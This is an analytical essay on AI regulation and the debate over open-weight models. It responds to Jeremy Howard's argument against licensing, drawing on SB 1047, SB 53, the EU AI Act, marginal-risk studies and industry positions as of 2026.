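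In his best example, from June, Howard showed how little computing it takes to change a model completely. The original response from Qwen 2, a Chinese model, was that Taiwan had never been a country. After another group fine-tuned the model for about 0.03% of the original training time, the response was that Taiwan was a sovereign state with a complex political status. Under one proposal, the original developer would remain responsible for a modified model unless the person modifying it had used more than 25% of the original computing. Qwen's developer would therefore have been responsible for behaviour it had trained the model to avoid.

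That does look unfair to the developer. But people also worry about open release because safety training can be removed just as easily. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), who backed SB 1047, called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not regard it as "an end in itself".

Howard also argued that the bill as written might miss nearly all large models, because it defined AI by its ability to influence its surroundings, and a newly trained language model only predicts words. He later added a correction, saying a California legislative committee had told him that the definition was originally meant for whole systems, as he had been recommending.

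Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was similar to Howard's. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. But he also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models, but they don't need a licence to train or release models.

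SB 53 partly matches each side's proposal. It covers models based on the amount of compute used to train them, with the same threshold that the white paper had suggested, but it mostly requires disclosure, which Howard had supported. Its high thresholds also exempt the small businesses he was worried about.

### Open models under the European AI Act

In 2023 Howard feared that the European AI Act, then in the European Parliament's draft, "may effectively ban open source foundation models". The final Act of 2024 is less restrictive of open models than he expected. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

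The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses such risk. This threshold is a tenth of the white paper's, and open models can exceed it. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download from July 2024, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

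None of these duties forbids publishing the weights, so the ban Howard feared did not happen. But the duty to mitigate a grave risk would still rule out open release if the only adequate way to reduce that risk were to monitor users or withdraw the model. Europe would then be close to the white paper's position, though without a licensing board.

Europe started to regulate general-purpose models before it regulated most of their risky uses. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk applications, the part Howard praised, were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

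Companies now have to work with these thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the amounts of computing that the laws specify. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law and does not depend on those amounts.

### The advice to wait

The white paper urged action despite uncertainty, but Howard thought uncertainty was a reason to hold back. "We have time," he wrote. Regulators would learn more about the technology and how society responds to it, whereas a bad rule might last for decades. He cited the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of an invention such as the printing press or the phonograph rises, peaks and fades. In the meantime, he wanted governments to build their own expertise so that they would not have to defer to industry.

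One of Howard's examples is a better argument for early regulation than for delay. To show how hard it is to undo a bad solution once someone profits from it, he cited an article that compared the rapid deployment of AI tools with leaded petrol. But companies sold leaded petrol, a harmful product, for decades before legislators acted.

The claim that there was time leaned on a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. By this they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable human work at or below human cost, including physical work. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

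$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.004$$

The third factor, 16%, is the chance that running such an AI would become cheap enough. Other factors cover whether capable robots are invented and whether wars, pandemics and obstructive regulation are avoided. The product of so many factors is very sensitive to their values. If each of the ten probabilities had been 0.9, the answer would have been 35%.

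As of late 2026, the forecast looks much too confident. AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled mathematical problems open for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading labs. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. AI still falls short of doing nearly all human work, especially physical work, so the forecast has not failed outright. But seventeen years remain, and several of the hurdles now look lower.

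Even a correct forecast would have been a poor guide to when regulation was needed. The white paper was about dangerous capabilities, which can come well before transformative AI. An AI can find serious software flaws, as Mythos did less than three years after the essay, without being able to lay bricks or nurse patients.

The forecast also fits badly with the rest of Howard's essay. Elsewhere he expects "increasingly fast cycles of technological development over the coming months and years", and writes that no data can support definitive predictions about how far AI will go. His warning about licensing assumes that AI may become the most powerful technology in history. If the chance of that within twenty years were below 1%, licensing would be a much smaller threat too.

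Waiting had some benefits. California ended up with SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, and Europe wrote an exemption for open models into its AI Act. But legislation is slow. SB 53 took effect 15 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Without a law made for the purpose, the Commerce Department resorted to export controls in June 2026.

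## Open models as a defence, and the appeal to the Enlightenment

Even with rules on how AI is used, society would have to cope with whatever people did with freely available models. Howard thinks it would cope well, and he bases this on his reading of history. For most of the past, he writes, frightened people put their trust in someone more powerful, and most societies kept "dangerous tools like education and power" for an elite. The Enlightenment, the European intellectual movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, sought safety by trusting society at large instead. Its thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education or the vote, and Howard asks the same about "the full power of AI".

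For the opposing view, Howard quotes Joseph de Maistre, a Savoyard writer hostile to the French Revolution: "Man in general, if reduced to himself, is too wicked to be free." Howard thinks the results of the Enlightenment have refuted this. He sees the same mistake in "elite panic", a sociologists' term for elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. His example comes from the writer Rebecca Solnit, who said that the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City turned the public against the one-party system and revived civil society.

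Howard uses "dislightenment" to mean a retreat from this trust. A society facing a new power and an uncertain threat centralises control and limits the power to a select few. He fears a return to "a feudal state" in which an elite owns the most valuable commodity, computing power.

Howard then argues for open release. He accepts that some people will use AI to hurt others, but says "most people are not Bad Guys" and most will use it to create and protect. Giving everyone the strongest models would therefore bring far more skill, and a much wider range of skills, to countering threats than a few companies could supply. He adds that open source is "not a silver bullet" and still requires care and study.

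### Is a powerful model like a vote?

Howard is broadly right about the history. Many people expected mass education and universal suffrage to end in disorder, and the countries that adopted both are now among the safest in the world. But Immanuel Kant, a leading Enlightenment thinker, thought that women and servants should not vote, and Howard himself says that the Enlightenment's promises took a couple more centuries to fulfil.

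It is much less clear that AI resembles voting or education. A malicious voter hardly matters, because millions of others outvote him. An educated criminal still needs accomplices to do anything on a very large scale. In a 2025 online discussion, one critic of the essay argued that the analogy fails here because a powerful enough AI could let one person do what used to take the cooperation of many.

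A little arithmetic shows why a good majority may not be enough. Suppose $N$ people have a model, a fraction $m$ of them try to do serious harm with it, defenders stop a fraction $d$ of the attempts, and each success does damage $L$. The expected damage is

$$N \times m \times (1-d) \times L$$

With 100 million users and one attacker per million, there are 100 attempts. If defenders stop 99% of them, one still succeeds. A country can tolerate another stolen database, but perhaps not an engineered pandemic.

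Howard gives a good reason to think that open release would raise $d$, the share of attacks that defenders stop. But it would also give more attackers access to the model. If the number of attackers rose from 50 to 100, defenders who used to stop 98% of attacks would have to stop 99% to keep the damage the same.

One can therefore favour restrictions without agreeing with de Maistre. Governments keep the smallpox virus in secure laboratories, and people don't generally see this as an insult to the public. The research on elite panic also does little to support the case against restrictions. It concerns how most people behave in disasters such as earthquakes, which don't give the dangerous few a new weapon, as open models might.

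### The example of open-source software

Howard's best evidence comes from open-source software. Nearly every website runs on an open-source web server and operating system, though early sceptics thought the idea of open source was crazy. Computer security experts also reject "security through obscurity", which means hiding how a system works in the hope that attackers won't find its flaws. Howard cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that if a handful of companies built all the leading models, the resulting monoculture might make security worse.

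OpenAI and Anthropic said they were building powerful models because nobody could properly study the risks without access to the best ones. Howard uses the same reasoning against them, arguing that academics who study cybersecurity or biological weapons need that access too.

The security record of open-source software is good but uneven. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in a common compression tool, and warned others before it reached most systems. But the Heartbleed flaw was in the public code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it.

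In both cases, programmers could fix the code and users could install the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publication helps defenders most when a fix is easy to make and distribute, which is truer of software flaws than of many harms from AI. A developer can publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker will keep the old one. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

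Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) carried this argument further in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They agreed that open source had brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far. But they thought some near-future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access. They reviewed arguments and did not measure the danger.

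### The atom bomb question

In the summer of 2023, GovAI held a webinar on the white paper. According to GovAI's *Webinar* (2023), two of the paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe, briefly summarised it. Howard and Irene Solaiman, policy director of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, then commented.

O'Keefe said in 2025 that he and his colleagues had pressed Howard on whether he would still think it good to open-source a certain AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like voting. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

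O'Keefe thought this was a perfectly reasonable opinion but a poor answer, because Howard had not said what the right policy would be if he was wrong, or acknowledged that people disagree about how much a given system will resemble a bomb. The criticism is fair if this account is accurate, but the account is one participant's memory of the exchange about two years later.

Howard could have given a better answer by pointing out that a model that finds software flaws can also help to fix them, whereas an atom bomb can't help to repair a city. He could have added that the same model could be more like a bomb in biology and more like a textbook in most other subjects. But this answer would weaken his position, because a developer who publishes a model's weights publishes all of these abilities together.

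### Did safety researchers make enemies needlessly?

O'Keefe gave this account in a discussion of *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), the text of a talk by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo said that some people fear anarchy, in which small groups can do enormous damage, and look to central control, while others fear that a few people will control the AI and look to decentralisation. He wanted institutions with checks and balances strong enough to deal with both dangers.

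A commenter wrote that safety researchers had failed to appreciate the second fear and had caused a "completely unnecessary polarisation" against themselves, citing Howard as his example. O'Keefe replied that Howard was a bad example because the white paper had acknowledged his main points, and that Howard had made the debate more heated by comparing its authors to the counter-Enlightenment.

The commenter agreed that the essay was escalatory, but read those passages as descriptions of earlier opponents of democracy. He added that Howard saw centralised power as "the actual ballgame", so one mention of it on page 31 was never going to satisfy him. The commenter had skimmed the webinar again and found Howard much more persuasive than he had in 2023. O'Keefe answered that Howard had joined 10 or 20 minutes late and missed much of the presentation.

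O'Keefe has the better case on the wording, because Howard's abstract says that licensing proposals could roll back the gains of the Enlightenment. But Howard was attacking the proposals' likely effects, and he did not accuse their authors of wanting those effects.

They also disagreed about how to write policy papers. The commenter thought the backlash against safety advocates, including over SB 1047, should make those advocates ask what they could have done differently. O'Keefe feared researchers who tried to avoid making enemies would end up hiding what they believed. He preferred that they make their full case politely and let people like Howard answer it. He said he often cites Howard's essay, and he credited it with a "line of open-source discourse". O'Keefe was a target of the essay, so his comments are fairly good evidence that it had influence.

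### How much danger do released models add?

In 2023 both sides argued mostly from analogy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out in 2024 what a proper study of marginal risk would need. Researchers should:

1. name the threat;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist already;
4. show what open models add;
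5. consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the list to earlier work on misuses such as phishing and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not cover every step. They concluded that there was not yet enough research to establish the marginal risk. The risk was clearer for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

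OpenAI later ran a more direct test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model as a well-equipped attacker might, making it as capable as they could at hacking exercises and, with a web browser, at biology tasks related to creating threats. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model, but few developers have tested a release so aggressively.

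Any such comparison with what is already available can miss a gradual increase. If each new model adds only a little to the one before, every release can pass, even though the total increase after ten releases may be large.

Tests of a model also don't show what a person can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together represented the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the other group, which was no detectable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether that was more than luck.

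The trial supports Howard's side for the models of mid-2025, but less so in December 2026, when anyone can download much stronger ones.

### The gap between open and closed models

When Howard wrote the essay, he judged the best open language models to be about as good as the cheaper commercial ones, but not as good as GPT-4 or Claude. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag in hacking was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

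Such a short lag makes it harder for a company to keep a lasting advantage over everyone else, at least with the models it sells. It also supports Howard's doubts about enforcement, since an American licensing law would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

But a lag of six or seven months gives defenders little time. An open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would arrive in October or November. A hospital that takes a year to update its equipment would still have the old flaws then.

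### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, came close to the best American models in July 2026 and alarmed Silicon Valley. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, as a late addition, OpenAI.

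Several of Howard's arguments recur in the letter. The signatories wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that a few closed models would create "single points of failure", and that openness can be more secure than obscurity. They also conceded that nobody can easily trace or reverse the changes people make to released weights.

Neither fast.ai nor Answer.AI signed the letter, which does not mention Howard. He had borrowed the argument about single points of failure from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, so its appearance in the letter is weak evidence that he influenced the signatories. Later uses of feudal imagery like his are also weak evidence of his influence. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warned of "digital feudalism" but shows no sign of having taken the phrase from Howard.

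The letter also differs in emphasis. Its signatories wrote mainly about competition, lower costs and American leadership, and many of them stood to gain. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, complained that self-interest on every side had kept the debate shallow. He noted that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, while open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

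Artzi also found the comparison with open-source software incomplete, because programmers can donate their labour but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Some open models may also depend on distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If they do, the closed companies are paying for part of the open alternative. Konwinski, who shares Howard's worry about concentrated power, therefore rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons with enough resources to compete.

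### Anthropic's reply

Axios called Anthropic "the most prominent holdout" in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control.

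He disagreed about defence, thinking it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. His example was that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even if all went well. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence would settle the matter before release.

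This is a sensible reply to the atom bomb question, because nobody has to decide in advance what AI is like. But Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that failed. His call in June for powers over unsafe deployments implies that a government could block its release, which would be close to the white paper's deployment licence.

Project Glasswing lets partners use Anthropic's models for defence without holding the weights. The Next Web described it as the company's alternative to open release. This weakens Howard's inference, because defenders can have the best tools without everyone having them. But the project helps only the defenders Anthropic chooses, and Howard had worried since 2019 about small organisations that nobody would think to invite.

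Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, object to making people choose between a few powerful labs and the spread of strong open models without safety oversight. Mandatory testing with published criteria would be one way to avoid the choice, if independent testers ran it and small developers could afford it.

### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander fears AI takeover and doubts that open weights can last, but would not spend political effort on banning them now. Neither camp had taken this position. He thinks open weights could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", which is close to Howard's hope.

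Alexander expects a warning before any catastrophe, when criminals use open models for some expensive hacks and the public demands action. He expects a warning in biology too, because AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and most bioterrorists so far have killed nobody. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points to serve as a warning. He also counted on open models lagging the strongest closed ones by about six months, during which the closed models could help people prepare, but on Raschka's figures the lag is now about half that.

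A government that acted after the first disaster could stop later releases but could not recall the model that caused the disaster. Alexander's approach therefore suits hacking, where defenders can repair the flaws afterwards, much better than it suits biology.
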